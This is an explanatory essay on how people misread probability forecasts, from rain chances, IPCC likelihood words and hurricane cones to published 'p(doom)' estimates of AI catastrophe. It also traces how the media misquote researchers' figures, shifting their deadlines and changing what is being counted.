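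The psychologists first had 92 Americans rate five meanings of a 30% forecast. The raters judged the correct meaning, "days like tomorrow", the hardest to understand and imagine, the least useful and the least correct. A third gave it the lowest possible mark for comprehensibility. So the psychologists wrote a new correct answer, based on how forecasters run many simulations: rain will fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". The raters found this easier than "days", but still harder than the readings by time and region.

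In a second study, 114 Americans chose from a list that included the new wording, and 59% picked it. Another 20% chose the region, 10% chose the time, and 12% wrote their own answer. Excluding the written answers, 67% were correct, compared with 53% in an earlier study that recruited people through the same website and used the "days" wording. When the 114 were asked more directly which statement was "absolutely true", 73% recognized that it might not rain at all, while about a quarter thought that rain was certain and only the place or time was in doubt.

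| Study | Who answered | Answer that counted as correct | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 79 people in Oregon, mostly students | 30% chance at any one point | 39% |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | 103 people in New York | 30% of the days like tomorrow | about 67% |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | 647 people in four European cities | 30% of the days like tomorrow | 20–33% |
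| Morss and colleagues | US public | 60% of the days like tomorrow | 29% |
| Morss and colleagues | US public | rain likely at any one point | 19% |
| Joslyn and colleagues | US students, two experiments | can't tell how long or over what area | 43%, 52% |
| Fleischhut and colleagues | 1,004 people in Germany | 30% of the days with this forecast | 23% |
| *Not as gloomy as we thought* | 114 Americans online | 30% of the ensemble of forecasts | 59% |
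| *Not as gloomy as we thought* | the same 114 | not certain it will rain at all | 73% |

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The 67% and the 53% come from two separate studies rather than one experiment that randomly assigned people to a wording. The new wording can also be misread. When the psychologists asked 121 people in a pilot test what each answer was a percentage of, 29% thought that the "ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts" meant a set of forecasters. Someone who believes that three in ten meteorologists expect rain could have ticked the "correct" answer, especially as the list in the second study had no option about meteorologists. If 29% of the 59% who ticked it misread it this way, only about 42% had the right idea. The participants were also younger and better educated than the average American.

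But the pilot test also suggests that earlier surveys wrongly counted some people as misunderstanding the forecast. A quarter of those who read "it will rain for 30% of the time" thought it referred to a percentage of days like tomorrow, which is understandable because "30% of the time" is everyday English for "in 30% of cases".

The most popular wrong answer also varies between surveys. Berliners in 2002 preferred the time interpretation, while Germans in 2017 preferred the area interpretation. In Juanchich and Sirota's earlier surveys, about three people in ten chose the time and two in ten chose the region, but in their later one, which described a forecast for a whole state, the region was twice as popular as the time. If people had a firm misconception, they should give the same wrong answer each time. Many of them seem to have no particular reference class in mind until a researcher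 shows them a list, and then pick the one that sounds best.

The "days" wording can't explain all of the error, because people still make it when that wording is absent. Roughly half of Joslyn's students gave a length of time or an area that the forecast didn't contain, and a quarter of the 114 Americans were sure of rain. These results suggest that a quarter to a half of listeners take a chance of rain to mean that some rain is certain. The surveys that put the share at three-quarters or more mostly measure how awkward the right answer sounds.

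### Ten percent doom

No published survey of what the public takes "a 10% p(doom)" to mean has come to light. The misreadings of rain have fairly obvious counterparts, though, and all of those in the last column are untested:

| What some people think "30% chance of rain" means | What they might think "10% p(doom)" means |
|---|---|
| Three in ten meteorologists expect rain | One in ten AI experts expects doom |
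| It will rain in 30% of the region | AI will kill 10% of people |
| It will rain a certain amount | AI will do a certain amount of harm, about a tenth of the worst possible |

A reading by time doesn't carry over, because nobody goes extinct for 10% of a decade.

People may well mistake a percentage for a share of experts more often with AI than with rain. Weather forecasts don't usually mention how many meteorologists agree with them, but AI risk numbers often come from surveys of experts, and reports of those surveys include both probabilities and shares of experts. In the AI Impacts survey, the 5% that made the headlines was a chance of disaster, while the 40% was a share of researchers. A reader who confuses the two could conclude that only 5% of researchers are worried.

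Readers can just as easily confuse the chance with the death toll, since the usual definition of a global catastrophe contains its own percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, meaning a 5% chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity. The Institute evidently expects some confusion about what its numbers measure, because when it announced AIRO, it warned that its forecasts of AI incidents "are not forecasts of deaths alone". An incident can reach a threshold through 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

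These mistakes would push people in opposite directions. Someone who thinks one expert in ten expects doom will suppose the other nine see little danger, and may relax. Someone who thinks AI will kill a tenth of humanity believes more than 800 million deaths are certain. A certain loss of 10% of humanity does have the same expected number of deaths as a 10% chance of losing everyone, just as different weather conditions can produce the same 40% chance of rain. But the second person expects 90% of humanity to survive, and the speaker is unsure of that. A poll that measured only average worry could miss both errors, because they might cancel out.

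Speakers and listeners may also take an AI risk number to mean different things, in a way that has no parallel in rain forecasts. According to Axios, researchers inside an AI lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had given the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. This is a journalist's impression, not a survey finding, but at least one prominent speaker supports the part about researchers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". A listener who thinks of aircraft is supplying a reference class, all flights, which has a long record of safe landings and crashes.

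Gigerenzer's remedy of naming the class of events a percentage refers to works only in part for AI risk. A forecaster can explain that the figure isn't a share of experts or of people killed, but can't name the class it does refer to, because there are no past occasions on which forecasters said 10% and humanity died out on one in ten of them. The closest substitute is to adapt what the woman in Athens said about rain and say that if we had 100 lives, AI would end 10 of them. Murphy and Winkler's bet applies to unique events, but a bet on human extinction would be strange to explain to the public because no one could collect after an extinction.

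Joslyn's remedy is easier to borrow. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and a 90% chance that it doesn't" keeps the speaker's meaning and makes it harder to mistake the 10% for an amount of harm that is sure to happen. People could still think the percentages are the shares of experts who predict each outcome. Researchers could test the sentence with a questionnaire as short as the one in Eugene. The most useful question would probably ask whether a 10% chance of doom means that AI is certain to kill anyone, much like the question that 73% of Juanchich and Sirota's participants got right.

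### How numbers change when people repeat them

Murphy and colleagues concluded that people were confused about which event a rain forecast refers to. This confusion is a bigger problem for AI, because p(doom) has no official definition that readers can look up, as the chance of rain does. The Axios explainer notes that some speakers use p(doom) to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. It then lists several well-known people's estimates as if they could be compared. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the chance of extinction, but also lists people's estimates in a table as if they were comparable.

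Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appears in both lists. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that an interviewer asked him for his p(doom) at a conference in Washington on September 17, 2025. Amodei answered "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He gave no deadline and did not mention extinction. Axios introduced extinction by defining p(doom) for its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had used a similar definition and put Amodei's number at 10–25%. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted "badly" more broadly, to include threats to societal systems and serious misuse of AI as well as existential risks.

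A year later, in the post that launched AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that Amodei "has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades". It linked to the Axios report of the conference, which contains neither the extinction estimate nor the timeframe. The Institute specializes in writing forecasting questions with exact events and deadlines, so even specialists can misstate what a percentage refers to.

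The change matters because the Institute's next sentence contrasts Amodei's 25% with its expert panel's 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, as an example of how wildly forecasts vary. If the 25% refers to extinction, it is more than twelve times the panel's estimate, but Amodei's own words may not conflict with that estimate at all. The same panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. "Really, really badly" could mean anything between that and the death of a tenth of humanity, so a person could consistently believe all three numbers.

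People can also change the time period when they repeat a forecast. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in a much-quoted post that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk quotes that sentence accurately but a few lines later describes it as "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030", which shortens the period from ten years to a little over four.

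The 2030 date probably came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and to whom Hubinger was responding. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no probability, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported the claim without one. Hubinger gave a probability but a later date, so combining the two statements produces a forecast that neither of them had published. They are easy to confuse because "within the next decade" and "within the decade" differ by only one word, although on a common reading their end dates are about six years apart. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) used both phrases for Hubinger's estimate, one below the headline and the other in the opening paragraph.

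Small changes to the rest of the sentence were also common. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to 10%, which made Hubinger's lower bound the estimate. Maxwell also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in the quoted sentence but may reflect something else Hubinger wrote. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept "more than" but joined Hubinger's two sentences into one. Read literally, a 10% chance that AI *could* kill all humans is the chance that it becomes able to do so, which is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does.

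Of these changes, the one to the deadline affects the number most. If the risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, a 10% chance by September 2036 would amount to about 4% by the end of 2030. It would be lower still if the danger grows with time, and Maxwell reports that Hubinger considers the current risk low. Someone who thought the chance was 10% by the end of 2030, with the risk again spread evenly, would have to give about 22% for the full decade. In January 2031, readers who remember the 2030 version will think the danger has passed, though Hubinger's forecast will have more than five years left.

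## Words, percentages and small chances

A forecaster can describe the same chance as "unlikely", "10%", "1 in 10", or "a 10% chance that it happens and a 90% chance that it doesn't". The last three mean the same thing, but people react to them differently. People have particular trouble with very small chances, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, which both the expert panel and AIRO's models put below 1%.

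### What 327 studies support

The broadest evidence comes from a review for the US Weather Service, *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020), which collected 327 studies of how probability information affects people's decisions to protect themselves. A journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, followed in 2022. Only 29 of the studies came from the team's direct search of the weather and climate literature. The rest came from earlier reviews and reference lists, and many were from medicine and other fields. Two researchers scored every study on how far its results apply to the public, how well it establishes cause and effect, and how closely it relates to weather forecasting.

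The team reached two main conclusions: ordinary people can understand and use probabilities if communicators present them carefully, and probabilities generally lead to better decisions. The evidence behind the more detailed advice varies a lot:

| Advice to forecasters | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Give a probability instead of a definite statement | 15 studies, in one of the highest-scoring areas of research |
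| Put a number right beside any probability word | 7 studies, though research on wording scores low overall |
| Prefer "10%" to "1 in 10" | Mixed; 7 studies found no consistent advantage for either |
| If using fractions, write "1 in 5", not "20 in 100" | A few studies, mainly of how large the risk seems |
| Notice whether the wording points towards the event or away from it | Many studies, with low scores |

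Ripberger and colleagues call turning findings into advice the most subjective part of their work. They recommend "1 in 5" over "20 in 100", although one of the studies they cite found that the "1 in" form made pregnant women see a risk as higher without improving their understanding of it. They also misstate what a chance of rain means, giving its accepted meaning as rain "somewhere in the forecast area", which Murphy and colleagues had counted as a mistake.

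Newer reviews also conclude that people can use numerical forecasts. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for Britain's Met Office, rejects the common belief that people don't understand probabilities. It relies heavily on the American review, so it is only partly independent, but the Met Office also had its own evidence. More than 8,000 people played an online game in which they ran an ice cream business and used forecasts to decide when and where to sell. They did better with a specific number, such as 40%, than with a symbol or a rating of high, medium or low.

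Craig, Taylor and colleagues, in *Communicating uncertain climate futures*, reviewed 17 reviews, including Ripberger's and 12 about health. Four found that people understood numbers better than words. One on heart disease found that words worked well too. Even doctors and medical students commonly overestimated probabilities from diagnostic tests.

Most of these studies used numbers from weather records or medical trials, which limits what they can show about AI. Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, examined 413 experiments and found that researchers had neglected deep uncertainty, where nobody has a sound basis for assigning a probability. An AI catastrophe in 2050 probably belongs in that category. The participants are also rarely typical of the public. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2021), in *Communications about uncertainty in scientific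 climate-related findings*, reviewed 89 studies and found that only 8% had nationally representative samples.

### How people read "very unlikely"

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, which feel more natural than numbers and don't suggest false precision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, therefore uses words but gives each term a fixed range of probabilities. According to the list in Verma, Howgego and Padma, "very likely" means more than 90%, "unlikely" means less than 33% and "very unlikely" means less than 10%.

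Readers tend to take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than scientists intend, and "very likely" a lower one. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. In all 25 samples, their answers were closer to 50% than the scientists intended.

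One group of readers could consult the IPCC's table for converting probability words into numbers. The other group saw the number inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's interpretations were significantly closer to the official meanings and varied less between languages. Putting the number in the sentence evidently helps readers much more than giving them a separate table.

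Some of the pull towards the middle may come from the scale itself. The official limit for "very unlikely" is 10%, which leaves ten points below it and ninety above, so even careless answers will raise the average. But the official definitions also contribute. When Budescu's team asked people what the phrases meant in daily life, the answers covered much wider ranges than the IPCC's. The team redrew the boundaries to fit the American answers and tested them on the British and Australian ones. About 40% of those answers agreed with the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's.

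Other words are no clearer. In one medical case that Craig and colleagues describe, experts used "common" for a probability of 58.7%, and members of the public took it to mean anything from 10% to 100%.

People can also interpret vague words to fit what they already believe. Ripberger and colleagues found four studies of this effect, on subjects such as gun control and climate change, and it seemed stronger with words than with numbers. People who are good with numbers may be more prone to it. AI risk is becoming a political subject too, so people on both sides could take a phrase like "a real possibility" as support for their view.

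### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw listeners' attention to opposite outcomes. "There is a small chance that the river will flood" prompts them to think of reasons why it might, while "it is doubtful that the river will flood" prompts them to think of reasons why it won't. Psychologists call this property directionality.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents read forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". On average, they took "unlikely" to mean about 24% and "a small possibility" to mean about 19%. But when they had to complete a sentence about a flood, 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason against it, such as the area being far from the river. Only 20% of the "small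 possibility" group did, even though they thought the flood slightly less probable.

Another of the experiments compared four descriptions of the same IPCC forecast, which concerned global warming of 3°C. About 200 people read each version:

| Wording | Average estimate of how many scientists in 100 agree | Share of readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
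| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will *not* | 40 | 39% |

Like "a small probability", the number kept readers' attention on the event. The wording didn't significantly change how concerned they felt, though in a later experiment "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". The effect on attention is well supported, but it's still unclear whether wording affects concern.

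Going by the last row, stating an AI risk number as the chance that the event doesn't happen, such as "a 90% chance that AI doesn't kill everyone", would probably turn attention away from the danger. It might also make the forecast seem more accurate, since Ripberger and colleagues cite evidence that people judge a 70% chance of sun to be more accurate than a 30% chance of rain. Joslyn's students made fewer mistakes about rain when they saw both chances together. None of the four climate wordings gave both, so they can't show which one would hold people's attention.

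Directional words also imply what to do. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found in two experiments that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and that numbers did the reverse. The implied advice can become stronger when several people give it. In *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), people who heard two advisers call something "rather unlikely" concluded that it was "quite unlikely". If several heads of AI companies each call a disaster unlikely, the public may be more reassured than any one of them intended.

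### "10%" and "1 in 10"

For weather, the evidence favors percentages, although specialists in medical statistics often recommend frequencies, such as "10 out of every 100 patients". Mylne cites a study by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a percentage better than a frequency, even when the frequency stated what was being counted, such as nine out of ten computer models. In Met Office focus groups and interviews, people called "1 in 10" a long-winded way of getting to 10%. They also thought 73% sounded too precise.

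Joslyn and Nichols suggested two explanations. Americans have had decades of practice with rain percentages, and a weather forecast, unlike a medical risk, doesn't refer to a group of people. A p(doom) doesn't either, so writing it as "1 in 10" has no obvious advantage and may bring back the mistaken idea that one expert in ten expects doom.

The same problem affects icon arrays, which are grids of small figures with some colored in. Ripberger and colleagues found many studies in which these pictures helped people understand a risk. But an array with ten of its hundred figures colored red to show a 10% chance of human extinction looks the same as one showing the death of a tenth of humanity.

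Chances written as "1 in X" are also awkward to compare. AIRO's launch figures of 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100 become roughly 1 in 213, 1 in 17 and 1 in 8, so the second number shrinks as the risk grows. Craig and colleagues found that people compare risks more easily when the second number stays the same. AIRO's three figures could be written as 47, 600 and 1,230 in 10,000.

It is hard to predict which version would sound most alarming. Some people focus on the first number and neglect the second, so they would find "47 in 10,000" worse than "1 in 213". The pregnant women who reacted more strongly to "1 in" had the opposite tendency.

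### Below one percent

Percentages are especially easy to misread when an event is rare, according to Ripberger and colleagues. Rounding to "less than 1%" doesn't help, because the phrase covers both AIRO's 0.47% and the one in 30 million that members of the public gave for extinction in the 2022 tournament, which is about 140,000 times smaller. One listener might take "less than 1%" to mean never, and another might take it to mean nearly 1%.

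Words are no clearer for small chances, because two habits can skew their meaning in opposite directions. People tend to hear a higher probability when the outcome is worse. Ripberger and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% and a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. But people also tend to use "improbable" for things that have never happened, meaning close to 1% instead of the 10–20% a forecaster might intend. Human extinction is both the worst outcome and one that has never happened, so people could take a "slight chance" of it to be larger than the speaker meant and "improbable" to be smaller. No known study measures the net effect for AI.

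Whether a small number seems small also depends on what people compare it with. Mylne points out that most people would consider a 10% chance of a shower low, but a 10% chance of a hurricane may be very high, because the usual chance is probably far below 0.1%. Anyone who knows the usual chance can see that the forecast is at least a hundred times higher, but there is no usual chance of AI catastrophe to compare a forecast with.

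Comparison scales are meant to fill this gap. One kind, the risk ladder, lists risks from smallest to largest so that readers can see where a new one falls. Ripberger and colleagues report that ladders can improve people's understanding of very small or long-term risks, but that people who struggle with numbers may need familiar risks marked on the ladder. The tournament's list of rare events resembled a ladder, and people's estimates fell sharply after they saw it.

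These results are compatible, because the tournament asked people to produce a number, while a published ladder helps them interpret someone else's. The choice of comparisons can still affect how large the number seems. AIRO's 0.47% looks tiny next to its own 12.3% for 2100, and enormous next to a list of one-in-a-million accidents. A ladder should include familiar risks both larger and smaller than the number.

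### From "meaningful risk" to 50%

Published estimates of AI risk vary widely. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reports a warning by the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic. The 50% figure is more than a hundred times AIRO's estimate for the same year, although "risk to humanity" may cover much more than the death of a tenth of the population.

Converting the numbers to the IPCC's words hides most of this spread. The table gives the narrowest official phrase that fits each one:

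| IPCC phrase | Official meaning | AI risk numbers that would fall here |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | more than 90% | Roman Yampolskiy's 99% |
| Likely | more than 66% | Superforecasters' 70% for a smaller AI disaster by 2050 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Jurkovic's 50% by 2030 |
| Unlikely | less than 33% | Amodei's 25%; Hinton's 10–20%; AIRO's 12.3% by 2100 |
| Very unlikely | less than 10% | AIRO's 6% and the expert panel's 2%, both by 2050 |
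| Exceptionally unlikely | less than 1% | AIRO's 0.47% and the panel's 0.3%, both by 2030 |

Calling Hinton's estimate "unlikely" would be correct by the official definition, but it would make his warning sound reassuring, because listeners would start thinking of reasons why the disaster won't happen.

Speakers who want to warn people choose other words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. "Meaningful" makes clear that people should take the risk seriously, but it could mean 2% or 40%.

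AI companies and pollsters often use vague phrases too. If a company describes the risk from its model as "very low", readers can't tell whether it means 5% or 0.01%. If a poll offers "somewhat likely" as an answer, two people who both think the chance is 5% may choose different answers.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed up the survey of 272 experts as a "one-in-five chance" that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm. MIT Sloan picked out the 18 risks that were "more than 10% likely" to cause a catastrophe. Because Axios gave a fraction for a few dangers and MIT Sloan gave a minimum for many, a reader who sees both could easily think the experts had changed their minds.

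Where understanding matters most, Ripberger and colleagues advise giving the number alone or putting it before the words. AIRO's 2030 figure could be written as "a 0.47% chance, or about 1 in 200, which is very low but not zero".

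## How cones, ranges and dates are misread

A forecaster who is unsure can publish a range instead of a single value. The range may be an area on a map where a hurricane could go, a pair of temperatures for tomorrow or a span of years in which AI could match human ability. People misread ranges in distinctive ways, and researchers have studied the map that the US National Hurricane Center issues for tropical storms far more than any other example.

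### How forecasters draw the cone

The map shows where the storm is now and a white shape that widens from there towards the places the storm may reach in five days. Most people call this shape the cone of uncertainty. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, the cone represents the probable track of the storm's *center*. Forecasters mark where they expect the center to be at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead, and put an invisible circle around each point. The cone is the area the circles sweep out along the track.

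The forecasters size each circle using their errors over the previous five years. For the 24-hour circle, for example, they choose the radius that would have contained two-thirds of their 24-hour errors. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles (45 miles) at 24 hours, 95 (109) at three days and 200 (230) at five days. The cone widens only because forecasts are less accurate further ahead.

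Every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same set of circle sizes, whether it has wandered for days or kept to a steady course. The storm's center should end up outside the cone about a third of the time. If it never did, the circles would be too big, just as a forecaster would be badly calibrated if it never rained when they gave a 30% chance.

The cone doesn't show how large or strong a storm is, or where its wind, rain and storm surge (the seawater it pushes ashore) will do damage. A hurricane's effects can reach hundreds of miles from its center, so a town outside the cone may flood even if the storm follows the forecast track exactly.

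### The skinny black line

In 2004, when four hurricanes struck Florida in two months, the map also had a thin black line down the middle of the cone, joining the forecast positions of the storm's center. *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) reconstructs how people interpreted the map.

From 5 a.m. on Thursday, August 12, until 11 a.m. on Friday, the forecast line for Hurricane Charley on every map ran over Tampa Bay. At 2 p.m. on Friday it moved about 100 miles south, to Charlotte County. Charley came ashore there at about 3:45 p.m. with winds of 145 miles an hour, and many residents had not left.

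Max Mayfield, then the Center's director, argued that nobody should have been surprised. Charlotte County had been inside the cone for four days and under a hurricane warning for 24 hours, and at 5 a.m. on the day of landfall the Center put the chance of a strike there at 50%. The forecast was very good by the Center's standards, but anyone who had been following the line down the middle of the cone had less than two hours' notice.

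A government survey after Hurricane Charley suggests that many people followed the map. In the areas most exposed to flooding, 53% of people around Tampa Bay had evacuated, compared with 31% in southwest Florida, which includes Charlotte County. About half of the southwesterners who stayed said they would have left if Charley had looked likely to hit them directly. This is the closest the study comes to showing that the map changed behavior, but Broad and colleagues don't claim that it did. Official orders, the kind of house people live in, their pets and their fear of looters also affect whether they leave.

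By then forecasters knew about the problem. Of 101 articles about the cone in Florida newspapers, 42% told readers not to focus on the line, and Mayfield joked about engraving that advice on his tombstone. Some television stations erased the line from their maps. The newspapers may have added to the confusion, since 38% of the articles used the name "cone of probability", which can sound like the area the storm will probably hit.

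The Weather Service then asked the public to choose between three maps and received 962 responses. The original, which included the line, got 540 votes, a version with dated points but no line got 121, and a series of colored circles got 201. The vote was a poor test of understanding, because anyone could answer and most respondents already visited the Center's website. Some praised a map for showing things it didn't show, and others wanted to keep the map they were used to. One person complained of having "mentally connected the dots", which suggests that removing the line doesn't stop people from imagining one. The Center kept the line, and now offers the map both with and without it.

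### A storm that seems to grow

People also misread the cone's widening. In an experiment that Ruginski and others published in 2016, people looked at forecast maps and estimated how much damage a hurricane would do at various places. Those who saw a cone expected more damage along the center of the track at a later time than at an earlier one, while those who saw several possible tracks expected less. The researchers suspected that the first group thought the widening cone meant the storm was growing.

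In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) tested 179 students at the University of Utah, few of whom had been through a hurricane. Each student saw a map with either a cone or separate tracks, the storm's present size or wind speed, and a red dot for an oil rig. The students had to assume that the storm would hit the rig and estimate the storm's size or strength when it did. Neither map showed anything about future size or strength, so the sensible answer was "the same as now".

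Students who saw the cone expected a larger and stronger storm along the middle of the forecast than students who saw separate tracks. On a nine-step scale, the difference was about two-thirds of a step for size and almost a full step for strength. Afterwards, 70% of the cone group agreed that their display showed the hurricane growing over time, compared with 39% of the others. The cone is meant to show that forecasters become less certain about the path, but only 39% of the cone group agreed that their display showed this, compared with 53% of the others.

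Utah students may be unusually inexperienced, but Floridians also have trouble with the cone. Evans, Broad and colleagues (2021), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, showed a cone map to 2,847 Florida residents in an online survey and asked true-or-false questions about it:

| Mistaken belief | Share who held it |
|---|---|
| The map shows the forecast size of the storm | 44% |
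| The map shows where damage will occur | 40% |
| Areas outside the cone are not predicted to be damaged | 48% |
| The cone shows all possible paths of the center | 48% |
| The dotted part of the cone shows the storm at its largest | 58% |

The two 48% figures show that the public as a whole doesn't know where the danger ends. Henson (below) and others have quoted them as evidence that nearly half of Floridians think a hurricane can't leave the cone, but if everyone had guessed at these true-or-false questions, about half would have been wrong. The figures therefore don't show how many people firmly believe that the danger ends at the edge. Guessing alone would not produce the 58% in the last row, so many people must actually have believed that the dotted area, which marked days four and five of the forecast, was the storm at its biggest.

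Respondents with more education gave fewer correct answers on some of the questions, although older and wealthier respondents did better. The sample was younger and better educated than the state's population.

Treating the edge of the cone as the limit of the danger has done harm. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*, calls this the "containment effect" and gives the example of Hurricane Ian in 2022. Less than 36 hours before landfall, the forecast track still ran to the Tampa Bay area, as it had with Charley. Ian turned towards the right-hand edge of the cone and came ashore near Fort Myers, and its surge flooded Naples, well outside the cone. At least 161 people died, though nobody has worked out how many of them were relying on the map.

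### Many lines instead of one

If the cone's shape misleads people, forecasters could instead draw the possible tracks as separate lines, closer together where the storm is more likely to go. Fewer of the Utah students who saw such a map thought the storm was growing than of those who saw the cone. Their wind estimates also fell more steeply with a rig's distance from the middle of the forecast, perhaps because they noticed the lines thinning out.

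The lines caused a new error, though. Padilla and colleagues showed 43 other students two oil rigs about 100 kilometers apart and asked which would suffer more damage. The better choice was always the rig nearer the middle of the forecast. Students picked the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when a track ran through the nearer one, but in 304 of 688 when a track ran through the farther one. A third experiment, which let students answer "equal damage", gave much the same result. *The Powerful Influence of Marks* likewise found that people expect more damage at a place that a track line touches.

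The lines are only a sample of the paths the storm might take. A line crossing a particular rig means nothing, because a different sample would have crossed a different rig. Students who avoided the error people make with the cone made a smaller version of the Charlotte County error, which is to check whether a line passes through one's home.

Separate tracks still seem better for someone who wants a general picture of the risk, but they are worse for someone who wants to know about one address, which is what most people want from a hurricane map.

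### Redrawing the cone

Designers have found it hard to improve on the cone. In *Beautiful Visualizations Slain by Ugly Facts*, Millet, Cairo and colleagues (2020) listed the most common misconceptions and drew two new versions that they expected to be more attractive and easier to understand, but the results were mixed. Explaining to viewers what the cone means makes them less likely to state the misconceptions, but it less reliably changes how much damage they predict.

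The Center has changed its map gradually. In 2024 it tested a version that added hurricane watches and warnings for inland areas, and the University of Miami's *Cone of uncertainty graphic to feature more information* (2024) reports that findings by the university's researchers were helping to refine the experimental graphics. The map became official in 2026. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026) lists the changes and attributes them to feedback from the previous two hurricane seasons. Forecasters now shade all inland areas under a warning and draw the whole five-day cone in solid white, without the dotted section that 58% of Floridians misread.

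The National Hurricane Center issued a second experimental map alongside the official one during the 2026 season, and this one changes the cone itself. Forecasters can be wrong about a storm's direction or its speed, and the old circles combine the two errors. The new method measures them separately and replaces each circle with an ellipse, which can be longer along the track than across it. The ellipses use the 90th percentile of past errors, so the storm's center should fall inside each one 90% of the time.

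Henson explains that four or five days ahead, most of the error is in the storm's speed, so going from 67% to 90% makes the cone longer but not much wider. The old cone was drawn from circles, which are as wide as they are long, so part of its width came from errors in timing.

The 90% cone is a practical compromise for people who treat the edge as a safety line. They will still misread the edge, but the storm's center will cross it one time in ten instead of one time in three. The drawback is that more people will be inside a cone and see nothing happen, which is why the Center had kept to two-thirds since 2007. The new cone still describes only the storm's center, so it doesn't show the flood risk in a place like Naples.

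The evidence for the 90% cone so far comes from past storm tracks and concerns how often the storm's center stays inside the cone. We can't tell from this whether viewers understand it any better. The National Hurricane Center invited comments until November 30, 2026, but comments may be a poor guide to understanding. In the 962 comments from twenty years ago, people tended to prefer what they knew, and some misunderstood what they preferred. A test like the one with the oil rigs would show more.

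### Ranges of temperature

People make the same kind of error with forecasts that have no map. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, gave people temperature forecasts with ranges. A forecast high of 42°F, for instance, might come with a range of 36°F to 48°F, which had an 80% chance of containing the actual high. When people saw the range as a graphic, more than a third mistook the top for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. People who saw the range only in words and numbers rarely made this mistake.

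A deterministic reading mistakes a display of uncertainty for a definite statement about what will happen. Someone who sees a forecast range of 36°F to 48°F and expects 48°F by day and 36°F at night has understood both numbers but missed the uncertainty. People make the same mistake when they think a 30% chance of rain means rain over 30% of the region, or that a widening hurricane cone means the storm will grow. Each reading seems to fit the display, so they have no reason to reconsider it.

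Readers can misread a range of years in the same way. Suppose a forecaster says that human-level AI will arrive "between 2028 and 2045", meaning at a single, unknown moment in that period. In everyday English, dates like these usually mark the beginning and end of something, such as a war. Readers could easily take the forecast to mean that AI will reach human level gradually, starting in 2028 and finishing in 2045. Some researchers expect a gradual change, which makes the misreading harder to notice. No known study has tested how people read such a range, but researchers could do so with the temperature questions almost unchanged.

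### When in the window?

Forecasters can seldom name the date of an earthquake or volcanic eruption, so they give the chance of one within a stated period. Most forecasters of AI catastrophe do the same. This leaves the listener to decide how the danger is spread within that period.

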